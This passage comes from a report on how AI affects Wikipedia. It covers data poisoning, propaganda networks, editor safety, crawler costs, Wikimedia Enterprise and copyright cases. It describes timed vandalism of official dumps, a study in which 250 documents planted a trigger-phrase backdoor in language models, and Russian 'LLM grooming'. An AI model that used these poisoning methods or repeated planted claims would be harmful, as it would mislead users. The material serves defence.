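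A watermark works only if the model's developer adds one, and paraphrasing can remove it. Identifying text as machine-written also doesn't show whether it is true. A label would do more to prevent circular sourcing if it recorded the pages the model had used, because an editor could then see, for example, that a date on a travel site came from Wikipedia.

### Snapshots and preserved human text

A dated snapshot is a copy of a work as it stood on a particular day. A Wikipedia snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very little chatbot text. *Context Collapse* (2026) recommends adding synthetic text to such human-written data instead of overwriting it, for the reason Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave.

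Schaeffer and colleagues think preserving early copies of the web requires no extra work because the leading AI companies already have them, but that doesn't help a university or new company that has none. Shumailov and colleagues warn of a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected their data before chatbots were common. Wikipedia is easier to share than most of the web, because its software keeps dated versions of each article and its licence lets anyone copy them. A public archive should give priority to Wikipedia's small language editions, where a few thousand machine-written articles can outnumber the human-written ones.

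Old text can't replace new text, however. A snapshot from 2022 contains nothing about a station that opened in 2025, and it still has the mistakes people had made by then. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to have continued access to new human writing as well, which for Wikipedia depends on volunteers continuing to write.

Snapshots can also help editors find false claims whose cited sources copied them from the article. An editor can compare the date a claim first appeared in the article with the date of its source. The coati's nickname entered Wikipedia in 2008, and the newspaper story later cited for it was from 2010, so the story may have copied the article. Software could run the same comparison on millions of footnotes and flag sources that are newer than the claims they support. A newer source can still be independent, for example if a historian found a station's opening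 date in the railway's own ledger. The editor has to check whether the source identifies the ledger or just gives the date.

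## Protecting articles and editors from deliberate manipulation

A footnote that cites a source newer than the claim it supports is usually an honest mistake, but sometimes somebody wrote the source or the claim to deceive. People have tried this on Wikipedia since its early years, and chatbots have made it more rewarding. A flattering sentence that a company slipped into an article used to reach only the people who opened that article, but a chatbot can now repeat it to people who never see the article, its warning tags or the talk page where editors are disputing it.

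Propagandists have noticed that they may be able to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote him in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard.

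Planted falsehoods and undisclosed paid editing corrupt articles directly. Threats against editors also make articles less accurate, but more slowly, by driving away the people who would have corrected errors.

### Vandalism that survives in official copies

The Wikimedia Foundation makes official copies of Wikipedia's text at regular intervals, and developers who want the text are supposed to download those. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that someone who could predict when an article would be copied could get a false statement into the copy, even if editors soon removed it from the live article.

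The researchers made no edits to test this. They conservatively estimated that a malicious edit could have reached the official copy for 6.5% of English articles, based on how predictable the copying was and how long editors had taken to undo past edits. The median for 35 other language editions was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. These figures measure the opportunity for damage rather than actual damage, and the researchers expected blocks and limits on rapid editing to stop anyone from coming close to them.

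Researchers have proposed two defences. First, the Wikimedia Foundation could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would be live for only about a tenth of the copying period, and roughly 90% of such edits would miss the copy. Second, the Foundation could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made during that time. On the English Wikipedia, editors had made half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%.

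Both defences work best against vandalism that somebody notices soon. The reversion times exclude false statements that nobody reverted, and a day's delay would not have caught the claim about John Seigenthaler, which lasted four months. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could choose quiet articles, or languages with few editors. A developer could get similar protection without the Foundation's help by comparing two copies made a month apart. The developer would leave out any sentence that was new in the first copy and gone from the second.

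### How few documents can alter a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training text were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, designed the documents to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but the 250 that worked were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

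The 250 poisoned documents taught the models a response to the trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training text taught them a different one. But pages that give the true fact would contradict a false one, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could teach a model that Lyon is the capital of France. If 10,000 pages name Paris, they outnumber the 250 by 40 to 1. If only three pages give a railway station's correct opening date, however, 250 false ones would outnumber them by more than 80 to 1. The danger may therefore be real for obscure facts, although the experiment didn't test any facts.

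Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to plant falsehoods for AI models is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites have few human visitors,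 so several researchers think they are aimed at AI models.

Wikipedia pages also link to some of the sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to them on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian and Ukrainian editions together had 79% of the links, and the English edition had 133. DFRLab thinks parts of the pattern look strategic, but a count of links can't show who added them or why. An editor looking for local news from Crimea could easily have cited one of these sites without knowing what it was.

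How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims depends heavily on the questions. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories and reported that they repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5% supported a false claim. They also found that 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those disputed the claim or called it unverified. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own test was small, with 13 English questions on a single day.

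The Pravda citations have been attributed to data voids, topics that good sources barely cover, so that a search turns up bad ones. Nearly all of the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details missing from the mainstream news. But a data void can also result from manipulation. Inventing an event, such as the capture of a village, creates a void because honest reporters don't report it as news.

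The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, tested two newer models on such claims in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those answers (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). GDI chose questions that the models were likely to get wrong, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

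The largest test suggests that Russian sources that operate openly are a bigger problem than the covert Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Only 1% of the citations to these sources were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly run Russian state media and institutions.

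The answers were generally factual but rarely disclosed that a source was linked to a state. The share of citations to state-linked sources didn't rise before the election, which suggests they came from the assistants' ordinary search behavior rather than a campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found these sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation.

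State media can also influence models through training, so a government that controls a country's newspapers may have little need for a covert network. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### Why blocking websites isn't enough

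The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda sites from their training data, along with other sites under European Union sanctions. Companies can also block sites from a chatbot's searches, but the benefit is uncertain. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which it retrieved any of them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before.

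Blocklists can miss propaganda, probably in part because the same claims also appear on other sites. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, includes propaganda on mainstream websites, and a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported the propaganda. Wikipedia's editors can blacklist a site, which makes the software refuse any edit that links to it, but someone can still cite the same claim from a newspaper that copied it.

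Editors can also help fill the void once a reliable source has addressed the claim. If a war-monitoring group reports that it has found no evidence that a village was captured, an editor can add that to the article, and a chatbot will then have something better to retrieve.

### Editors with hidden clients

Since 2014, the Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them, and the English edition's conflict-of-interest guideline asks them to suggest changes on the talk page instead of editing the article. A press officer who follows these rules can get a wrong revenue figure in the company's article corrected. The rules don't stop someone who hides their connection to a company, so other editors have to find it.

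Editors looking for manipulation usually start with how accounts behave. A new account that writes a polished article about an obscure company and then disappears looks suspicious, and more so if several accounts do the same thing in the same style. A small group of trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can then look at technical data such as internet addresses to see whether one person is probably running all the accounts.

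In 2015, editors of the English Wikipedia used such methods to uncover a scheme they named Orangemoody, after one of its accounts. Its operators approached businesses whose draft articles other editors had rejected and offered to get the articles published for a fee. Some later demanded more money to protect the articles from deletion. The editors blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The fraud would have been hard to detect from any single article, because the best evidence was in the connections between accounts.

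State-backed editing is harder to prove, because a paid editor and a sincere patriot may make the same change. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* says Russian organisations have paid people to edit Wikipedia. Other editors can still judge an edit by its sources, whatever the motive.

Page protection makes covert campaigns slower and harder to run. On the English Wikipedia, administrators can limit editing of a page to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits, the same requirement as for publishing new articles. For the most contentious subjects, including the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, an account needs 30 days and 500 edits. These limits stop most throwaway accounts, including those of unapproved AI agents, but they also keep out a historian who has just joined, and a group willing to wait can eventually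 meet them.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee can consider private evidence and ban even experienced editors from a subject. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The committee rules on conduct, such as secretly organising votes, and leaves questions of content, including which account of a war is correct, to the other editors.

### Threats against editors

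Most editors use pseudonyms, which can hide paid campaigns but also protect honest editors from imprisonment. Repressive governments have sent volunteers to penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). In 2022, a court in Belarus sentenced Pavel Pernikaŭ to two years in prison, partly over his Wikipedia edits. Human rights groups reported in 2023 that Saudi Arabia had imprisoned two volunteer administrators, sentencing Osama Khalid to 32 years and Ziyad al-Sofiani to eight.

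In the United States, the pressure has mostly consisted of investigations and threats to identify editors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and target editors it accused of abusing their position, according to Techdirt's *Heritage Foundation Presentation Details Plans To Doxx And Target Wikipeda Editors* (2025). In April 2025, Ed Martin, then interim US attorney in Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation questioning its tax-exempt status.

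That August, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, asked the Foundation for information about editors as part of an inquiry into bias. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. In October, Senator Ted Cruz sent his own letter about left-wing bias. The dispute continued into 2026, and The New York Times reported that by July the Foundation was spending more on lobbying and enlarging the team that protects volunteers.

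The simplest protection is to hold little information about editors, because nobody can seize or leak data that the Foundation has deleted. In late 2025 the English edition also stopped publicly showing the IP addresses of people who edit without an account. Experienced volunteers who fight abuse can still see them, so the change protects honest editors without making covert campaigns much harder to trace. An edition is also vulnerable if all its administrators live under one government, so it should recruit some who live elsewhere.

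Threats against editors can damage articles. If the editors who watch a politician's biography quit out of fear, the next false sentence added to it may stay. No study has measured how often this happens, but an edition could count how many experienced editors are still active on its most contentious pages.

### The case that Wikipedia is politically biased

Critics can argue that Wikipedia is biased without showing that its editors lie. Its neutrality policy requires articles to reflect what reliable sources publish, and editors decide which sources are reliable. If the editors lean left, and so do the newspapers and universities they trust, the articles will lean left even when everyone follows the rules. A conservative who objects may find that editors have already ruled out the sources that would support the objection. Chatbots then pass any slant on to people who never chose to read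 Wikipedia. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticizes it, wants to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

Several studies support part of this case. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared about 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica*'s. In a 2024 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, David Rozado used an AI model to score the sentiment around politicians' names and found that it was somewhat more negative for those on the right. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found a moderate liberal lean in the news sources that Wikipedia cites, and differences in the outlets' reliability ratings didn't explain it.

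There is also substantial evidence against a large bias. Greenstein and Zhu found little difference in bias per word, because Wikipedia's articles were longer. They also found that the gap shrank as editors revised an article more. Sentiment is a poor measure of slant, since an accurate biography of a politician convicted of fraud will sound negative. A difference in source ratings isn't proof of bias either. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that American conservatives shared more low-quality news on social media than liberals did, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A fair process might therefore reject more right-wing outlets than left-wing ones.

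On balance, coverage of American politics probably leans moderately liberal, particularly in its choice of news sources. These studies don't show that the articles are mostly false, and they provide little evidence about coverage of other countries or of subjects such as chemistry.

English Wikipedia banned Sanger in 2026 over the way he recruited followers to change its rules. Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, defended the ban in Techdirt and argued that the rules already support balanced articles, but also described "glaring gaps" in neutrality and verifiability in many moderately controversial articles. One possible remedy is to recruit more conservative editors and treat them well, since Feng Shi and colleagues found that politically mixed groups of editors tended to produce better articles.

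### Answering a complaint that comes with a threat

Suppose a member of Congress complains that a biography mentions a politician's trial but not the acquittal, and demands the names of its editors. An editor can easily check the complaint and, if it is right, should add the acquittal the same day. The names would not help anyone judge the article's accuracy, so the Foundation should resist handing them over by every legal means. Ignoring the omission because of the demand for names would leave readers, and any model trained on the article, with a misleading account.

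A complaint that the source ratings are biased against right-wing outlets takes longer to settle, but editors could test it. They could take a random sample of news stories from outlets on the left and the right, remove the outlets' names, and ask a politically mixed panel to check the facts. If right-wing outlets had worse ratings than left-wing outlets with the same error rate, the critics would be right and editors should change the ratings. If outlets with similar error rates had similar ratings, the critics would need better evidence.

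## Setting terms for access, attribution and payment

Volunteers correct Wikipedia's biographies at almost no cost to the Wikimedia Foundation, but the Foundation pays to deliver the corrected pages to everyone who requests them. Many of those requests now come from AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. The Foundation can slow the crawlers down, ask the companies to pay, or press them to credit Wikipedia. But it has limited power to insist on any of this, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text for profit without paying.

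### What the crawlers cost

In April 2025 the Foundation's engineers reported that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs that collect openly licensed pictures for AI models, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*.

Crawlers that collect text strain the servers differently. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which deliver them cheaply. This suits human readers, who tend to want the same pages at the same time, such as when a famous actor dies. But a crawler works through everything, including articles that nobody has opened for months, and the central servers have to supply those. According to the engineers' post, which The Signpost reprinted, bots accounted for at least 65% of the most expensive traffic but only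 about 35% of page views. By those figures, the average bot view caused about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as the average human view.

The 65% is bots' share of one kind of traffic, not the share of the Foundation's donations spent on serving them. Part of the cost is staff time, because engineers keep having to block crawlers that would otherwise slow the site for readers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes crawlers that also hit its bug tracker and code review site, which few ordinary readers visit.

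Tarkowski and Valdelli's newer figures suggest that machine traffic is no longer growing, although they write that it is. Views by bots that identify themselves fell from 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion, or 18.4% of all views, in March 2026. If bots of every kind made 35% of views that month, disguised bots made about 3.2 billion, down from 4.5 billion in September 2025. These figures don't include image downloads, so the cost may not have fallen as much.

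Smaller organisations have fewer defences. OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, reported coordinated scraping from 100,000 internet addresses in one week, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. In a 2025 survey of 43 heritage institutions, 27 blamed AI training bots for recent surges in traffic. Websites also get fewer visitors in return for being crawled than they used to. According to the internet company Cloudflare, Google crawled about two pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025.

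### Four ways to deal with a crawler

| Method | What the AI company gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free bulk copies | All the text in a few large files | The copies go out of date, and companies can ignore them |
| Rate limits | Ordinary pages, but slowly | A crawler can spread its requests over many addresses |
| Blocking | Nothing | It can shut out researchers and readers by mistake |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Fast, structured data and technical support | Companies have to choose to pay |

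Bulk copies are the cheapest solution overall, since one download can replace millions of page requests. But a general-purpose crawler treats Wikipedia like any other website, and an engineer would have to spend time setting up an exception. Crawling saves the company that time but leaves the Foundation's donors to pay for the traffic, much as Hardin's factory owner leaves other people to bear most of the harm from his waste.

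Rate limits work on crawlers that identify themselves. But if the limit is ten requests a second from each internet address, a scraper with 100,000 addresses could make a million requests a second without exceeding it. A much lower limit might catch the scraper but would also lock out a school where hundreds of pupils share one address. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, but crawlers can ignore it, and one that disguises itself as a browser probably will.

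Wikimedia Enterprise is the Foundation's paid service for companies that use a lot of its data. It began in 2021, before the chatbot boom, and Google was its first paying customer. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* says the paid plans include daily copies, a live stream of changes, much higher request limits, and help from staff. A free plan offers the same articles with less frequent updates, so customers are paying for delivery. A company that trains a new model twice a year may need only the free copies, but a search engine that needs the latest version of an article has a good reason to pay.

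The service also supplies some information about quality. Its data now link each reference to the text it supports and include scores for how badly an article needs more references and how risky its existing ones are. A developer could have a chatbot look for a second source before answering when an article scores badly, though customers do not have to use the scores this way.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise earns

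Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up 148% from the year before, and a profit of $3.9 million. This was its first full year of profit, and the profit covered the losses from earlier years with about $646,000 left over. The revenue was 4.0% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total, implying a total of about $207 million. The Signpost described that total as a record, so crawlers haven't pushed the Foundation into financial trouble.

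The service had 13 customers on its paid tier, including some that paid in kind or were on a trial. In January 2026 the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. Smaller partners include Ecosia, a search engine, and Pleias, which trained models on synthetic text from Wikipedia articles. Tarkowski and Valdelli noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the partners, but customers can stay anonymous, so the public list could be incomplete. The $8.3 million excludes any contracts signed after June 2025.

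Before Enterprise existed, Google gave the Foundation more than $10 million in donations. Google could have stopped at any time, since no agreement required it to continue. A contract at least commits the customer to a price for a set period, and it gives the Foundation a regular chance to raise issues such as attribution.

### What the licence can require

Wikipedia's share-alike licence allows reuse under certain conditions, but a company can ignore those conditions if the law already allows its use without a licence. In the United States, that depends mainly on whether the use counts as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The Signpost points out that many developers get Wikipedia's text through Common Crawl, a collection of web pages whose publisher relies on fair use rather than each site's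 licence.

Even where the licence applies, it covers wording, not facts. Suppose an article describes the opening of a railway station in 1887 in two vivid sentences. A chatbot that repeats those sentences would have to credit the article and link to the licence. A chatbot that lightly rewrites them may have made an adaptation, which would have to carry the same licence as well. But if the chatbot just answers "1887", it has used only a fact, so the licence can't impose any conditions. Short factual answers are therefore the hardest to get credit for, although they are the ones readers most need a source to check.

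Share-alike would apply to the model itself only if a court decided both that training needs permission and that a trained model is an adaptation of the text. Even then, the Foundation would be in a weak position to sue, because editors keep the copyright in what they write and an article may have hundreds of authors.

The licence also never requires payment. If courts ruled that every use by an AI company needs permission, newspapers could charge for it, but Wikipedia's editors have already given that permission for free to anyone who meets the conditions. Such a ruling could therefore get Wikipedia more credit, but it wouldn't by itself bring in any money.

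### The Foundation's brief in the OpenAI cases

The most important pending case for these questions is in New York. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases are now together before Judge Sidney Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs want a ruling that the companies infringed copyright by pirating books and copying them for training. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them.

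On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation asked for permission to file a brief supporting neither side in the copyright case between publishers and OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, sets out the Foundation's three positions. Like OpenAI and Microsoft, it argues that training is probably fair use. It sides with the publishers on retrieval, arguing that a chatbot that fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers is probably not making fair use of them. It also argues that scraping a page shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law.

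The Foundation has an interest in defending training because it builds machine-learning tools that its volunteers use. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) notes that the brief mentions models that help editors and find illegally posted personal information. On retrieval, the Foundation warns against letting companies "snub licensing terms and fragment the flow of knowledge" between authors and their audiences.

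If scraping isn't a use, as the Foundation's third position holds, the Foundation can't rely on copyright to stop the crawlers it complains about. Copyright would be a poor tool for that anyway, since the licence already allows copying. The harm from scraping is the load on the servers, which a limit on requests addresses directly.

| What the court might decide | What an AI company would have to do with Wikipedia's text |
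|---|---|
| Training and retrieval are both fair use | Nothing, unless it has agreed to in a contract |
| Training is fair use, but reproducing retrieved text is not | Meet the licence's conditions when an answer reproduces or adapts the wording |
| Neither is fair use | Meet the conditions in answers, and possibly in training too |

The second outcome, which the Foundation wants, is practical because a chatbot can link to a page it has just retrieved but usually can't trace a fact it learned in training. But if the ruling creates legal obligations for answers based on a fetched article and not for answers from memory, some companies may retrieve less, and readers would get older facts without links. Others may have the chatbot reword everything to avoid copying, which can remove a word like "probably" that made a sentence accurate.

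Other outside briefs disagree about whether AI companies can license their training data. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* argues that training is fair use and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors and publishers, argues that strong markets for AI training licences already exist. The disagreement matters because courts give weight to lost licence fees. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers are buying fast access to text that they may already copy for free. Its sales show that AI companies will pay for good data, but they don't support the Copyright Alliance's argument, which depends on companies paying for permission.

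Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues more broadly against the companies that judges who count only the benefits of AI will miss the damage to the sources it draws on, such as Wikipedia. A court could reasonably consider that damage, but it has several causes. Most of the fall in Wikipedia editing came long before chatbots, and fair use has little to do with whether someone pastes a chatbot's text into an article.

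Earlier American rulings don't settle the question of fair use. Two California judges ruled for AI companies on it in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the Copyright Alliance argues that OpenAI and Microsoft are wrong to rely on those rulings. Anthropic later paid about $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Wikipedia's editors could hardly bring a similar claim, because Wikipedia is free to download. Stein allowed 56 outside briefs to be filed on 6 November 2026, and fair use was still undecided later that month.

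### Whether charging for access is enclosure

Some supporters of free knowledge would say the Foundation has no grounds for complaint. Volunteers chose a licence that allows commercial use, and AI has brought their work to hundreds of millions of people. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that this should count as a success by the original logic of free knowledge. If the Foundation starts deciding which uses deserve access, it might later refuse a use that benefits the public.

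But a licence to copy the text doesn't include unlimited use of the servers that host it. Wikimedia Enterprise argues that large companies should pay for their heavy use so that donors don't have to subsidise them. In Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Tarkowski calls the service one of the most important innovations in openness in decades. He likes that it is voluntary and gives Wikimedia some control over how machines use its work.

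Critics of AI companies often speak of enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common fields into private property between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers lost rights to graze animals and gather firewood, which many of them depended on to live. Williams argues that AI makes a new enclosure of science and other shared knowledge possible. Companies build private models from the shared work, which stays open to readers, but large amounts of machine-written text wear out the people who maintain it. Williams thinks this can be unjust even if courts find it legal.

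Williams considers the reply that AI companies are like fertilizer makers, who sell farmers something that makes the land more productive. Williams answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the companies hope to make fortunes. This is a fair point about who gets the money, but it doesn't show that the commons is worse off, since a fertilizer maker can get rich while the harvest improves. For Wikipedia, a better test is whether AI saves editors more checking than it creates, and the evidence on new text is discouraging so far.

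In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) think the Foundation's own deals with AI companies look uncomfortably close to enclosure. They consider a price for heavy commercial use a minimal condition of fairness, but regard terms that are "opaque, concentrated, and negotiated without meaningful community oversight" as enclosure. They wrongly state that the Foundation began to pursue deals only after November 2025, when Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, publicly urged AI companies to pay. Enterprise already had 13 customers on its paid tier by June 2025.

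Tarkowski and Valdelli point to Reddit and Stack Overflow as clearer examples of enclosure. Both sites restricted access to what their users had written and then sold it. Anyone can still download every Wikipedia article for free. The deals would become more like enclosure if the Foundation made the free copies less complete, or published them less often, to sell more subscriptions. Editors can watch for this by comparing the free and paid versions each year.

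The critics have a stronger case about secrecy. The prices aren't public, and customers may hide their names. The Foundation reviews paying customers for human rights risks and notifies its board in advance of large or unusual contracts, but editors can't tell whether one company supplies a tenth of the income or most of it. The Foundation could answer much of this criticism by publishing each customer's share, without the name if necessary.

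### How a cap would work

Khattar and Kostakis propose limiting how much of Wikimedia's budget can come from any one company or industry. The Foundation has partly done this since May 2025, through a formal policy that caps Enterprise's income at 30% of the Foundation's total revenue so that most of the money still comes from donors.

The 30% limit would let Enterprise earn about $85 million, ten times what it earned in 2024–25. That is more than 30% of that year's $207 million total, which is $62 million, because every dollar that Enterprise earns also raises the total. If all other revenue is R, the most that Enterprise can earn is x, where x = 0.3(R + x), or x = 0.3R/0.7. R was about $199 million that year.

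| Other revenue | Most that Enterprise could earn | Total revenue at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $199 million (2024–25 level) | $85 million | $285 million |
| $133 million (a third lower) | $57 million | $190 million |
| $100 million (half as much) | $43 million | $142 million |

Enterprise's revenue is still far below the cap. Enterprise aims to grow by at least 10% a year, and at that rate it would take about 25 years to reach the $85 million cap. If it repeated its 148% growth every year, it would pass the cap in the third year. As the table also shows, if fewer readers see the donation banners and donations fall, the cap falls too, just when the Foundation most needs other money.

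Even with a limit on total commercial income, one customer could supply most of it. If a single company paid half of Enterprise's $8.3 million and then left, Enterprise would go from a profit of $3.9 million to a small loss, but the Foundation would lose only 2% of its revenue and could manage. If commercial income reached $62 million, a customer paying half would contribute the equivalent of 15% of the Foundation's current revenue, and a threat to leave would be much more serious. A separate limit of 5% per customer would be about $10 million today, more than all the customers pay together. The Foundation could adopt this limit now without giving up any current income, but doing so would be much harder once a large customer had exceeded it.

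The Foundation's board controls the contracts, so it could enforce both limits, but it could also repeal them. Requiring a public consultation before any change would make repeal harder. A cap protects the Foundation's choices about where to spend money, although it doesn't pay for any fact-checking. A large customer couldn't order changes to articles, because the Foundation doesn't write them, but it could push the Foundation for better data feeds at the expense of tools for editors.

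### A levy on heavy use

Khattar and Kostakis also want AI companies to pay a levy for heavy use. If machines make about 6.7 billion page views a month, as the March 2026 figures imply, a charge of a tenth of a cent per view would raise about $80 million a year.

The Foundation would never collect that much. Many of the views come from ordinary search engines, which still send it readers, and disguised bots can't be billed. Companies that did receive a bill could switch to the free bulk copies. Switching would still reduce the load on the servers, so a charge on traffic may be worth having even if it raises little money and can't be relied on to fund anything else.

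To collect money from companies that use the free copies, a government would have to tax them. It could base the tax on their revenue from AI, which is easier to measure than how much they benefit from Wikipedia. It would then have to divide the proceeds among encyclopedias, newspapers, archives and many others, all of whom would argue for a larger share. The people running a reference work that depended on the tax would also have to worry about offending the government, a serious risk when politicians are already demanding editors' names. Paying the money through an independent body, under a fixed formula, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

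### What the money could pay for

A levy or subscription makes articles more accurate only if someone spends the money on checking them. Khattar and Kostakis suggest reserving income from AI companies for under-resourced language editions, community governance and support for contributors. The Foundation's board could do this without anyone else's permission.

Enterprise's profit of $3.9 million, about $13,000 for each of 300 language editions, could pay for yearly audits of them all, because checking claims is cheap compared with running servers or training models. If the Foundation paid auditors $30 an hour, a 17-hour audit of 200 claims would cost about $500, and auditing every edition once a year would cost about $150,000, or 4% of the profit. The true cost would be higher, because some claims need a second checker and some languages have few qualified people, but even five times that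 amount would be only a fifth of the profit.

Using the money to pay people by the amount of text they produce could do harm. The Open Knowledge Association's paid translators added errors that volunteers then had to find. Paying auditors to report problems and leaving the changes to volunteers avoids much of this harm. The Foundation could also buy access to newspapers and books for editors who can't get them, such as the Korean editors who accepted English references without checking them.

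### Credit without a court order

A company can agree to give credit even when copyright law doesn't require it. According to Wright, *The Atlantic* has a deal under which ChatGPT is supposed to link to the magazine's articles when it cites them. The Foundation could ask for similar terms in Enterprise contracts, including a link even when an answer uses only a fact. It could enforce those terms against customers, but not against companies that use the free copies.

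Technical standards could reach more companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block announced in December 2025, maintains a standard that lets AI agents connect to outside sources of data. Tarkowski wants Wikimedia to join and raise the question of credit. If the standard passed along an article's title, version date and licence with its text, a chatbot could easily show them. A company could still choose not to, and in December 2025 the members were nearly all technology companies, so Wikimedia would have little influence. Similarly, a website can state in machine-readable form how it wants AI companies to use its work, but without a law or contract behind it, this signal helps only with companies that already want to respect it.

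Crediting Wikipedia in AI summaries would bring back few readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite Pew research in which only 1% of people who saw an AI search summary clicked on a link inside it. The links are still worth having, because the few people who check an answer are the most likely to notice a mistake.

Companies could also give Wikimedia useful information at little cost. Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest reporting what people ask about, which answers users rate badly, and where coverage is thin. If a thousand people in a week told a chatbot that its answer about a railway line was wrong, an editor would know which article to check first. Companies would have to limit these reports to totals, so that nobody could trace a question to the person who asked it. The reports might improve accuracy more than the companies' subscription fees do.

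### Publicly funded AI

Tarkowski and Valdelli think payments from AI companies are not enough, because the companies would still control how people reach the knowledge. They want Wikimedia to help build public AI, meaning systems that are open to everyone, serve public goals and are accountable to democratic institutions. They name existing projects such as Apertus in Switzerland and SEA-LION in Singapore as possible allies. They hope that by 2030 Wikimedia and its partners will run AI services that use the commons to answer questions and send readers back to Wikipedia.

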